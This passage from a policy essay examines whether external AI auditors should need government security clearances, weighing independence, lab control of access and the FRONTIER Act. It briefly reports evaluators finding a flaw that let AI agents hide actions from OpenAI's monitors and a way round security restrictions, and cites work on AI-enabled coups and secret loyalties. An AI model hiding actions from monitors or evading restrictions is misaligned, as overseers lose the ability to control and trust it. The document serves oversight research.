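The requirement would also change how people could contest a decision. RUSI uses "securitisation" to mean a government recasting an issue as an urgent threat so that a small circle can decide it without the usual debate and disclosure. People treated Burns's removal as the political decision it was. Reporters found out within days and asked about Anthropic, and a member of Congress demanded an explanation. If an agency had refused him a clearance instead, it could have declined to discuss an individual's case, and many people would have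 assumed that his file contained something damaging.

There are two good replies to this. The first is that the public arguments of 2026 achieved very little, since by November the centre had no permanent director and its regular reports had not resumed. The second is that someone who is refused a clearance usually gets written reasons and an appeal, which is more than Burns got. But the appeal would only consider whether she was a security risk, not whether an official had simply disliked her last report.

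At least for private evaluators, the worry about securitisation is therefore more convincing than the claim that little would change. Today, an official who wants to keep a METR researcher out of OpenAI has to persuade the company, which might refuse or tell a reporter. Under a clearance rule, the official could delay the researcher's application for a security clearance.

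## What kinds of trustworthiness an AI auditor needs

A government veto over private evaluators might be worth accepting if clearances identified people who would audit a lab well. But someone can be trustworthy in one respect and not in another. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that people need well-placed trust, not simply more trust. In a 2013 talk she explained that this means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. Her example was a primary school teacher she knew, whom she would trust to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

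O'Neill also complained that institutions tend to judge professionals by what is easy to measure and control, even if it has little to do with the quality of their work. A security clearance could easily become such a measure for AI auditors, because governments already have a system for granting one.

An AI auditor's trustworthiness has at least six parts, and a vetting rule could check each of them separately:

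| Part | What a clearance tests | What it misses | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping secrets | Past breaches and honesty during vetting | Whether one lab's secrets could reach another through her later work | Her record at other labs; controls on devices and files |
| Technical competence | Nothing | All of it | Faults she has found in real systems or planted tests |
| Resistance to bribery and coercion | Debts, foreign ties, conduct open to blackmail | Shares in the lab, hopes of a job there | Disclosure of assets and job offers |
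| Independence from the lab | Almost nothing | Fees, friendships, the lab's control over access | Contracts, accounts and recusals |
| Independence from the government | Nothing | Her dependence on the agency that cleared her | Her government income; who can end her access |
| Willingness to report unwelcome findings | Honesty towards investigators | Whether she would publish a finding that cost her work | Past reports; drafts compared with published versions |

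### Secrets, bribes and blackmail

Clearances are most useful for keeping secrets, and labs have many worth protecting. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI fear that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. But an evaluator who has always kept state secrets could still remember one lab's methods and reveal them to another.

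Practical controls can replace some of the need to trust an auditor. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo Research has a norm of "least privilege", which means showing sensitive information to as few people as practical.

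The labs have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two labs at once and having employees observe them as they work, Reuters reports.

Clearance checks on debts, foreign ties and vulnerability to blackmail make sense against foreign spies, but a lab can influence an auditor in more socially acceptable ways. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists regular contracts, shares, bonuses linked to the company's performance and later jobs. It gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. A clearance adjudicator would notice an auditor's unpaid debts but could easily see no problem with her shares in an American AI lab.

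### Technical competence

Evaluation methods may be too immature to support a certificate of competence, the obvious addition to a clearance. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that a test result meant much outside the test setting.

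An auditor's actual work is better evidence. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. To assess a team without a track record, a standards body could plant known faults in a test system and count how many the team found.

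A competent auditor also needs to notice when data is missing. During the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. The researchers then had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they warned in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones rightly treats this as a weakness of the investigation, but readers should want an auditor who admits such weaknesses in print.

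### Independence from the lab

The most useful guide to independence is by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, who want auditors to be "free from commercial or political influence". Their rules against commercial influence come mostly from financial auditing:

- Lead auditors hold no direct shares in the lab, and everyone else on the team discloses theirs.
- Audit firms avoid depending on one client and keep auditing separate from consulting.
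- Payment doesn't depend on what the auditors find.
- People wait for a period before moving between a lab and its auditor, in either direction.
- Firms disclose their conflicts of interest and the terms on which they work.

Outside AI, auditors often treat a client as too important if it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier labs. They would also let someone who recently left a lab advise on a narrow technical question, as long as she didn't lead the audit.

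Even if payment by results is banned, an auditor may fear that she will lose the next contract if her report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the field to make progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models in which auditors don't depend on the companies they audit. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits. But these rules would also restrict whom those groups could hire and how they could earn money.

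The voluntary AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues also cite it in support of two other principles, that payment shouldn't depend on results and that auditors should choose their own methods. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, which is stricter than Brundage and colleagues' proposal to let junior team members keep their shares if they disclose them.

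Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture looks weak by these standards. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Giving everyone on Accenture's team a security clearance would not remove these business ties.

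Goodfire's position at OpenAI is harder to judge. According to a report in The Information that thezvi relays, OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but thezvi thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

### Independence from the government

Brundage and colleagues say much less about how to prevent political influence. The safeguards in their section on independence mostly concern money from AI companies and jobs at them. A rule-maker could similarly ask how much of an auditor's income comes from a government, whether she hopes to work for it, and whether an official can end her access.

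None of these questions requires asking what she thinks about AI policy. (The complaints about effective altruism at METR concerned people's beliefs, not any government's influence over them.) A clearance would make her more dependent on the government.

However, *Frontier AI Auditing* says that audits at the highest of its four "AI Assurance Levels" "may require multi-jurisdictional representation and security clearances". The levels differ in how much an audit relies on the company's word. At the lowest, an audit typically takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. At the highest, auditors could catch a well-resourced company that was trying hard to deceive them, and might even verify an agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues consider that level infeasible today.

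Those two requirements conflict if every auditor needs an American clearance, since foreigners ordinarily can't get one. The highest level also calls for several audit teams with no shared dependencies, but teams that all rely on one government for their clearances would share that dependency.

### What OpenAI's assessors can see and publish

An auditor who is willing to report bad news also needs a contract that allows her to do so. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside groups are the best current example, because the company and the groups have published many of the terms.

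Apollo Research gets access to relevant code, datasets and results from training runs, including the models' available reasoning, and can question intermediate versions of models. Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

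The other three groups have different terms:

- METR can sample model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.
- Transluce can see selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and results, and safety documentation. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access.
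- Goodfire says it will have "deep access" to internal models and systems, but Mother Jones found its terms the vaguest of the four.

thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

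Apollo will publish two reports, in which it can identify questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Conversations with staff have a stricter rule. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, and Apollo can't find a record of it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would learn that Apollo's evidence had a gap, but not that the monitoring might have been off.

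These terms are still better than earlier ones. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had the final say over which outside findings went into its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. Evaluators needed its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. After the 2026 summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

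Even with good terms, an auditor may be tempted to go easy on a lab. METR and Redwood told readers of their Hugging Face report that they had edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said the risk of deterring labs from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

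This is unusually candid, and it's good evidence that the need for future access can influence even evaluators who publish damaging findings. If they also needed clearances, they would have to worry about the government's reaction too.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Auditors also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers over their handling of sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside evaluator, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had all recently voiced concerns about AI in public.

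Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Talking to METR was his job, but he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he did so, without saying what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In an open letter, the three fired researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them (Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

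OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. They didn't specify what the breach was in the statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes at length.

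Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute. The accounts might be partly compatible, since an employee whose job is to brief an auditor could still share something he shouldn't. But if Korbak is right that OpenAI gave him no details, his former colleagues can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, and they may well say less to the next auditor, whatever OpenAI intended.

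The clearance guidelines treat improper disclosure of a company's information as a security concern. If overseers needed a clearance, a lab's disputed accusation could count against an employee who later applied to become one. A fairer process would give the employee a written allegation and let someone outside the lab check whether the information was a trade secret, evidence of danger, or both.

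### Foreign theft and abuse by people in charge

How much a clearance helps depends on which threat the rule-maker fears most. If the main threat is a foreign government stealing a model's weights, an adjudicator's questions about foreign contacts, debts and past breaches are relevant, and the lab may be unable to check the answers itself.

If the main threat is abuse by people in charge, the same system can protect the wrongdoers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use advanced AI to seize power. It describes three dangers:

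- Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse illegal orders, with AI systems that obey one person.
- Someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves.

All three depend on AI far more advanced than the systems available when Forethought published the report in April 2025. Forethought recommends auditing models for secret loyalties and having several independent groups test them, but warns that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. Overseers with clearances would be especially easy to remove.

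The worst case for an overseer is when officials and lab leaders cooperate. The lab controls what she sees, the government controls whether she can stay in the job, and both want her to keep quiet. This can happen without a coup, for example if an official has promised that a new military system is safe and the lab wants to keep the contract. Neither would then welcome a report that the model hides its mistakes.

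Secrecy still matters. Forethought also wants labs to have strong information security, including against their own senior executives. An overseer who handed model weights to a foreign government could give another group dangerous capabilities.

### The chance that someone reports an abuse

Suppose officials and lab leaders are misusing an AI system, and five overseers could notice. All figures in this example are assumed. If each overseer has a 50 per cent chance of reporting the abuse, and they decide independently, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, so the chance of at least one report is about 97 per cent.

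If all five hold clearances from one authority, it might silence them all by revoking their clearances or delaying their reports until nobody can act on them. If the chance of this is 40 per cent, the chance that at least one report gets out falls to 0.6 × 0.97, or about 58 per cent.

Adding a sixth cleared overseer would raise the chance of a report by less than one percentage point, and even a thousand couldn't raise it above 60 per cent. An uncleared overseer outside the authority's control would help much more, even if she saw less and had only a 30 per cent chance of reporting the abuse. The chance that everyone stays silent would then be 0.42 × 0.7, or 29 per cent, so the chance of a report would be 71 per cent.

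| Arrangement | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| Five independent overseers | 97% |
| Five cleared overseers; 40% chance that the authority silences them all | 58% |
| Six cleared overseers; the same 40% chance | 59% |
| Five cleared overseers and one independent uncleared overseer | 71% |
| The same six people, but whatever silences the five also silences her | 59% |
| Five cleared overseers; only a 5% chance that the authority silences them | 92% |
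| The same five and one independent uncleared overseer | 94% |

The uncleared overseer adds 13 percentage points only if she is independent of both the government and the lab. If the lab cancels her contract whenever officials silence the others, she adds less than one point. She adds only about two points if officials are unlikely to silence anyone, so the case for including her depends heavily on how much the rule-maker trusts the government.

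The 97 per cent figure is probably too optimistic as well. Five people who share an employer or rely on the same incomplete records are likely to miss the same abuse.

Including the uncleared overseer also increases the risk of a leak. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a serious abuse happens and a 1 per cent chance that she passes important secrets to a foreign government. Including her would then raise the overall chance of a reported abuse by about 0.6 percentage points and the chance of a leak by up to one point. She could still be worth including if an unreported abuse would do much more damage than the leak. The lab can improve this trade-off by giving her the incident reports, monitoring records and staff interviews she would need to recognise an abuse, while keeping her away from the model's weights.

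## How to vet overseers without giving one government control

An uncleared overseer adds the most protection when nobody who controls the other overseers can also remove her. A vetting rule therefore has to keep secrets safe without letting one official decide who checks a lab. A rule-maker can choose from five arrangements, or combine some of them:

| Arrangement | What it protects | Whom it excludes | Who can remove an overseer | How it fails |
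|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clearance for everyone | State secrets and the lab's secrets | Most foreigners, and people who won't apply or can't wait | The clearing agency or the lab | One authority can halt the whole assessment |
| Clearances only for classified tasks | State secrets | The same people, but only from those tasks | The agency for classified tasks, the lab for the rest | Officials classify more of the work |
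| An independent body with published criteria | The lab's secrets and the auditor's independence | People with conflicts of interest or no proven skill | The body, for published reasons | It has no intelligence files, and labs may ignore it |
| A mixed team | State secrets, with outsiders watching the rest | Few people | Different authorities for different members | Uncleared members have to take cleared colleagues' word |
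| Nomination by a legislature or court, clearance by the executive | State secrets and some freedom of choice | Nominees whom an agency won't clear | The executive, and perhaps the nominating body | The executive vetoes awkward nominees |

Requiring every overseer to hold a clearance has one advantage, which is that investigators with access to intelligence files check them all. But it also lets an agency veto people who would only read incident reports.

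Limiting clearances to classified tasks has some support from other industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared how nine audit regimes in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance divide work between public and private bodies. Public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify and failures could hurt outsiders. For AI, the paper would let private auditors handle governance, security and tests that use only a model's answers, while public bodies take a direct part in tests that look inside a model. It didn't measure how good the audits were. Its proposed division would also put government staff close to the most revealing evidence, so someone outside government should see those results too.

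Some people would go further and have the government do most of the checking. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from nothing. The claim about independence is plausible if it means independence from the labs. But Khan also warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use classified intelligence in evaluations don't yet exist in usable form.

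An independent vetting body could ask about competence and conflicts of interest, which clearances mostly ignore, and could make its checks stricter for people with more access, as the SL5 proposal does. But it would lack a government's authority. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) expected that an industry-led certification scheme for lab security would have more lenient requirements and weaker incentives to join than a government one. A vetting body that labs could ignore would have much the same problem. They also suggest giving developers more access to government vetting programmes. An independent body could use similar help by asking the government to warn it about a candidate, while still making the decision itself.

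Mixed teams keep people whom a clearance rule would exclude. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment can bring a greater diversity of perspectives and expertise. A team loses much of that diversity if every member has to pass the same government check.

Letting a court or legislature nominate overseers only partly limits the executive's control if the executive can still refuse to clear them. The surveillance court's judges, for example, can appoint only people whom the executive will clear. The nominating body would have more power if it could choose the replacement for anyone the executive refused and announce the refusal.

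For most labs, the best rule probably combines task-based clearances, an independent vetting body and a mixed team.

### Federal research centres as assessors

Liu's October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to check the government's classified testing of AI models. She names MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI labs, but they do rely on government funding.

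According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), contractors run these centres, but each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors it. Liu sees an advantage in her candidates' existing work with the agencies in charge of the classified benchmark. These ties help with access and skills, but they also mean a centre would be checking its own customers' work.

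Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and officials decide whether to authorise it. A centre could therefore tell the National Security Agency that its threshold for a dangerous model was wrong, and the NSA could ignore the advice without the public knowing. The proposal would be much stronger if the centre could publish an unclassified note whenever it disagreed with the decision.

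A sponsor other than the Pentagon might also help. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department. Scientists there could criticise an NSA test without risking a Pentagon contract, although the same president would control both departments.

Liu also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to powerful models. The institute would base the criteria on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. A hospital that officials left off the list could then argue that it met the criteria. The same method would work for overseers. A vetting body could publish what each task requires, so a rejected candidate would know what to dispute.

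### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to audits and pay them from an opt-in industry fee. A lab could no longer choose an auditor it expected to be lenient, and an auditor would have less reason to fear losing the next contract.

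But the clearinghouse would make the government more powerful. Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves warn that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode neutral oversight by federal agencies and increase partisan influence on them, so they conclude that Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors rather than do the audits. A president who could fire the clearinghouse's head could still influence the accreditation of every auditor in the scheme.

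Random assignment would reduce this risk. If a computer drew the auditor for each job from a published list, an official who wanted a soft audit would have to remove the tough auditors from the list, and outsiders would notice that more easily than a biased choice. The list would need enough qualified firms, which may be hard to find in a field of a few dozen organisations. The fee also needs some protection, because a lab that takes part voluntarily might withdraw after a harsh report.

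### What the FRONTIER Act says about vetting

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create licensed "independent verification organizations" and require the largest developers to hire one. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the bill, which was pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). OpenAI supports the audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

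The bill does not require verifiers to hold a clearance, pass a background check or be citizens. Applicants have to describe their methods and their staff's technical qualifications, and show that they are independent of the AI industry.

Vetting could still be added later. A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers and could make "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the scheme. Those might include a clearance requirement, but the bill requires public rule-making, so outsiders would normally get to object first. A lab could also impose "reasonable security protocols" on a verifier if they were "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A background check might qualify, but a government clearance would be harder to justify because that provision doesn't list national security as a purpose.

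The bill has good rules on reporting. Verifiers would send each report to the lab and the under secretary at the same time, so the lab couldn't negotiate over a draft that nobody else had seen. The report would have to describe any material limit on the verifier's access. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Verifiers would also have a strong reason to report problems, because a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless it had identified the problem and the lab had failed to fix it.

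Its protection against political influence is much weaker. "Independence" means independence from the AI industry, so a contractor that earned nearly all its income from the Pentagon could qualify. The under secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. That rule is sensible, but in a field that changes every few months, an official could probably use it against almost any verifier. Expert panels would advise on revocations, but the text doesn't make their advice binding.

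The bill gives labs more procedural protection than verifiers. A lab that receives an emergency order would get a written explanation, an expedited hearing and, once the order was final, court review. The bill gives a verifier facing revocation none of these. The Administrative Procedure Act would fill part of the gap. It normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem, but it makes exceptions, including one for public safety.

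One federal office would also have great control over the market. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the bill would block states from imposing new auditing duties on AI developers, and cites Illinois's SB 315 as one such law. Illinois then couldn't keep a separate group of auditors in work if the federal office's choices became political.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that licensing would create a market for independent verification and draw experts into it. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this model. Competition could make verifiers better, but ten competing firms would still need licences from the same office, so one authority could still silence them all, as in the reporting calculation.

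Two other parts of the bill spread power more widely. State attorneys general could sign up to receive verifiers' reports, which would make it harder for federal officials to suppress one. Large developers would also need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and the auditor wouldn't need a federal licence.

A few amendments would improve the bill a lot. It could require verifiers to disclose their government income as well as their industry income, and give them the same hearing rights as labs. The bill already requires Congress's audit office to report each year on the market for verifiers, including barriers to entry, and could require it to report the number of licences refused and revoked too. Congress could restore protection for employees who talk to verifiers. The June forerunner, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence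 Act of 2026* (2026), had a heading for whistleblower protections, but the July bill has none.

### Six safeguards and which need new law

A fair vetting process needs protection against bad decisions and against endless delay. How much of this needs new law depends on whether a private body or the government does the vetting:

| Safeguard | Private vetting | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | A contract can require them | Executive Order 12968 already does, with exceptions; a statute would be harder to undo |
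| Deadlines | A contract can set them | An agency can set targets; an enforceable deadline needs a statute |
| An appeal outside the clearing agency | A contract can name a panel | A president could create one by order; only a statute would bind the next president |
| Fixed terms | A contract can guarantee the job | A contract can protect the job, but not access to secrets |
| Continued access during an appeal | A contract can provide it | Needs a statute, which a president might challenge as unconstitutional |
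| Public counts of refusals and delays | The vetting body can publish them | Agencies could publish now; a statute could force them to |

A lab and an evaluation group could therefore adopt most of these safeguards now for unclassified work, which is another reason to require as few clearances as possible.

The outside appeal matters most, because a written explanation does little good if the agency that wrote it also makes the final decision. The appeal panel should be able to see the evidence, decide whether the person is a risk and examine whether her criticism influenced the agency's decision. Different institutions should choose the panel's members. For security clearances, *Egan* makes such an appeal difficult unless Congress clearly authorizes it.

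Continued access during a dispute is the hardest safeguard to get right. If an allegation alone suspends an overseer's access, an official can end her work by making one. But a suspected spy shouldn't keep working on model weights during a two-month legal dispute. The emergency procedure in the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives is a useful template, though it was written for restrictions on AI models. The commerce secretary could impose a provisional order immediately, but it would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide and would bear the burden of proof. The secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on essentially the same facts.

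Those time limits are too long for an embedded evaluator, who would lose more than a third of a four-month assignment to a 45-day suspension. A better rule would let a named official suspend her access at once if there was a specific and urgent risk. The suspension would lapse after ten days unless the appeal panel extended it. She would keep any work that the allegation didn't affect, and her assignment would be lengthened by the number of days she lost.

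Published figures should cover withdrawals and waiting times as well as refusals. In such a small field, a detailed table could reveal who was refused, so the vetting body might have to combine two years of figures.

### A team of twelve

In a hypothetical case, a lab agrees to a four-month assessment by twelve people, and a vetting body checks everyone's competence and conflicts of interest. Several universities and professional societies choose the body's board, and a pooled industry fee funds it in advance. The government decides only who can see classified information.

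| Group of three | Tasks | Extra vetting and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests | Compare the lab's results with the government's cyber benchmark; ask classified nuclear questions | The right type of clearance and a need to know |
| Model internals | Study the model's weights and training | The strictest private checks; lab devices; two people present |
| Behaviour | Question unreleased models; examine monitoring logs; run the lab's own hacking tests | Checks on foreign contacts; export licences where needed |
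| Records and interviews | Read incident reports; interview staff; check whether the lab follows its own policies | An identity check and a confidentiality agreement |

Nine of the twelve team members have no clearance. They include a British citizen in the behaviour group and, in the records group, a newspaper columnist and an activist with one old arrest. The columnist leads the team, so no agency can remove its leader by revoking a clearance. One of the three cleared members has criticised the government in public. No more than four members come from any one employer.

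The team sends its report on the same day to the lab, the vetting body and an authority outside the federal executive branch, such as a congressional committee or a state attorney general. The lab has 30 days to ask for the removal of trade secrets and details of unfixed security flaws. The vetting body settles disputes within ten more days. The team then publishes the report, noting what kind of material was removed and why. Any team member can attach a dissent.

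The cleared members write a classified annex for the agency and the congressional intelligence committees. They also draft a short public statement on whether the government's tests agree with the lab's. They need the agency's approval to publish the statement. If approval hasn't arrived when the report comes out, the report gives the date they asked for it.

### A foreign spy on the team

If a member of the records group worked for a foreign intelligence service, the light checks on that group would probably miss him. He would have no access to the model's weights or classified tests, but he could read about unfixed security flaws and learn which employees were unhappy enough for his service to approach. The lab should leave technical details of security flaws out of incident reports until it has fixed the flaws.

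A spy in the model internals group would be more dangerous. He could remember how the lab trained the model, though he couldn't easily copy the weights from a lab device with a colleague beside him. The vetting body could ask the government for any warnings about the three people in this group. It would treat a warning as evidence, not an order, and the appeal panel would see the basis for it. An intelligence agency might refuse to share its sources on those terms, and the vetting body would then have to decide with less information.

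Clearances for all twelve would do better on this test, though it's hard to say by how much. Government vetting can fail too, as it did with Klaus Fuchs.

### A lab hiding a failure

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the lab's monitoring system was off for a weekend. Managers have decided not to mention it, but an engineer tells the columnist. The behaviour group looks at the logs and finds no entries for those two days, which the lab blames on a storage fault.

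The hypothetical team has more freedom to report an employee's account than Apollo Research has at OpenAI. It can report the gap in the logs, the lab's explanation, and that an employee gave a different one, without identifying the employee. Readers would know what was in dispute even if the team couldn't settle it.

The design fails if the lab gives every group the same doctored logs. The team can make that harder by asking for evidence from another source, such as the cloud provider's usage records for that weekend. The engineer is still taking a risk. The contract can forbid the lab to punish staff for talking to the team, but a law would give much stronger protection to an employee who loses their job over it.

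### A government removing a critic

The columnist then publishes an article calling the government's cyber benchmark useless, and an angry official wants her off the team. The official can't remove her by revoking her clearance, because she doesn't have one. The official can complain to the vetting body, but its published criteria don't include opinions about the government.

The cleared critic is easier to remove because the agency could revoke her clearance or decide that she no longer needed access. Neither the lab nor the vetting body could stop it. She would move to the behaviour group, and the report would give the date of her removal and state whether the agency had explained it. If the agency removed all three cleared members, the other nine could still do everything except the classified tests.

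The official has other options. A new export restriction could immediately cut off the British member's access to the unreleased model, as the June 2026 order would have done. Or the government could press the lab to end the assessment, perhaps by hinting at the loss of a defence contract. The team's contract discourages this by letting the team publish its findings so far if the lab ends the work early. That makes the pressure more visible, but a determined government could still frighten the lab into stopping the assessment.

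### Signs that vetting is shaping findings

Outsiders will rarely see a document showing that an agency removed someone because of her report, so they have to look for patterns.

The timing of removals is a good first thing to check. Suppose an agency removes three overseers in a year, all within 30 days after one of two critical reports. If the removals were unrelated to the reports, each would have about a 16 per cent chance of falling in those 60 days, and the chance that all three did would be about 0.16³, or 0.4 per cent. That would be suspicious but not conclusive, because the three removals might have a single cause, such as a real leak, and anyone who searches through enough agencies will eventually find a coincidence.

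Differences between the findings of cleared and uncleared overseers would be better evidence if both groups had seen the same material. A vetting body could give both groups identical records with planted faults. If the cleared group found the faults just as often but described them more gently in its public report, caution would explain the difference better than lack of skill.

**Slower approval for bad news** is easy to measure if reports state when their authors asked for permission to publish. An agency that takes five days to approve a reassuring statement and fifty to approve a critical one should have to explain the difference. Critical findings may contain more sensitive detail, so the fairest comparison is between reports on the same kind of test.

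Missing subjects can matter as much as softened conclusions. If reports used to cover a model's military uses and then stop without explanation, readers should ask who changed the scope. They should also track where new overseers come from. If a growing share previously worked for defence contractors, and no known critic has joined in the past two years, the vetting may be narrowing the pool even if the official refusal rate is close to zero.
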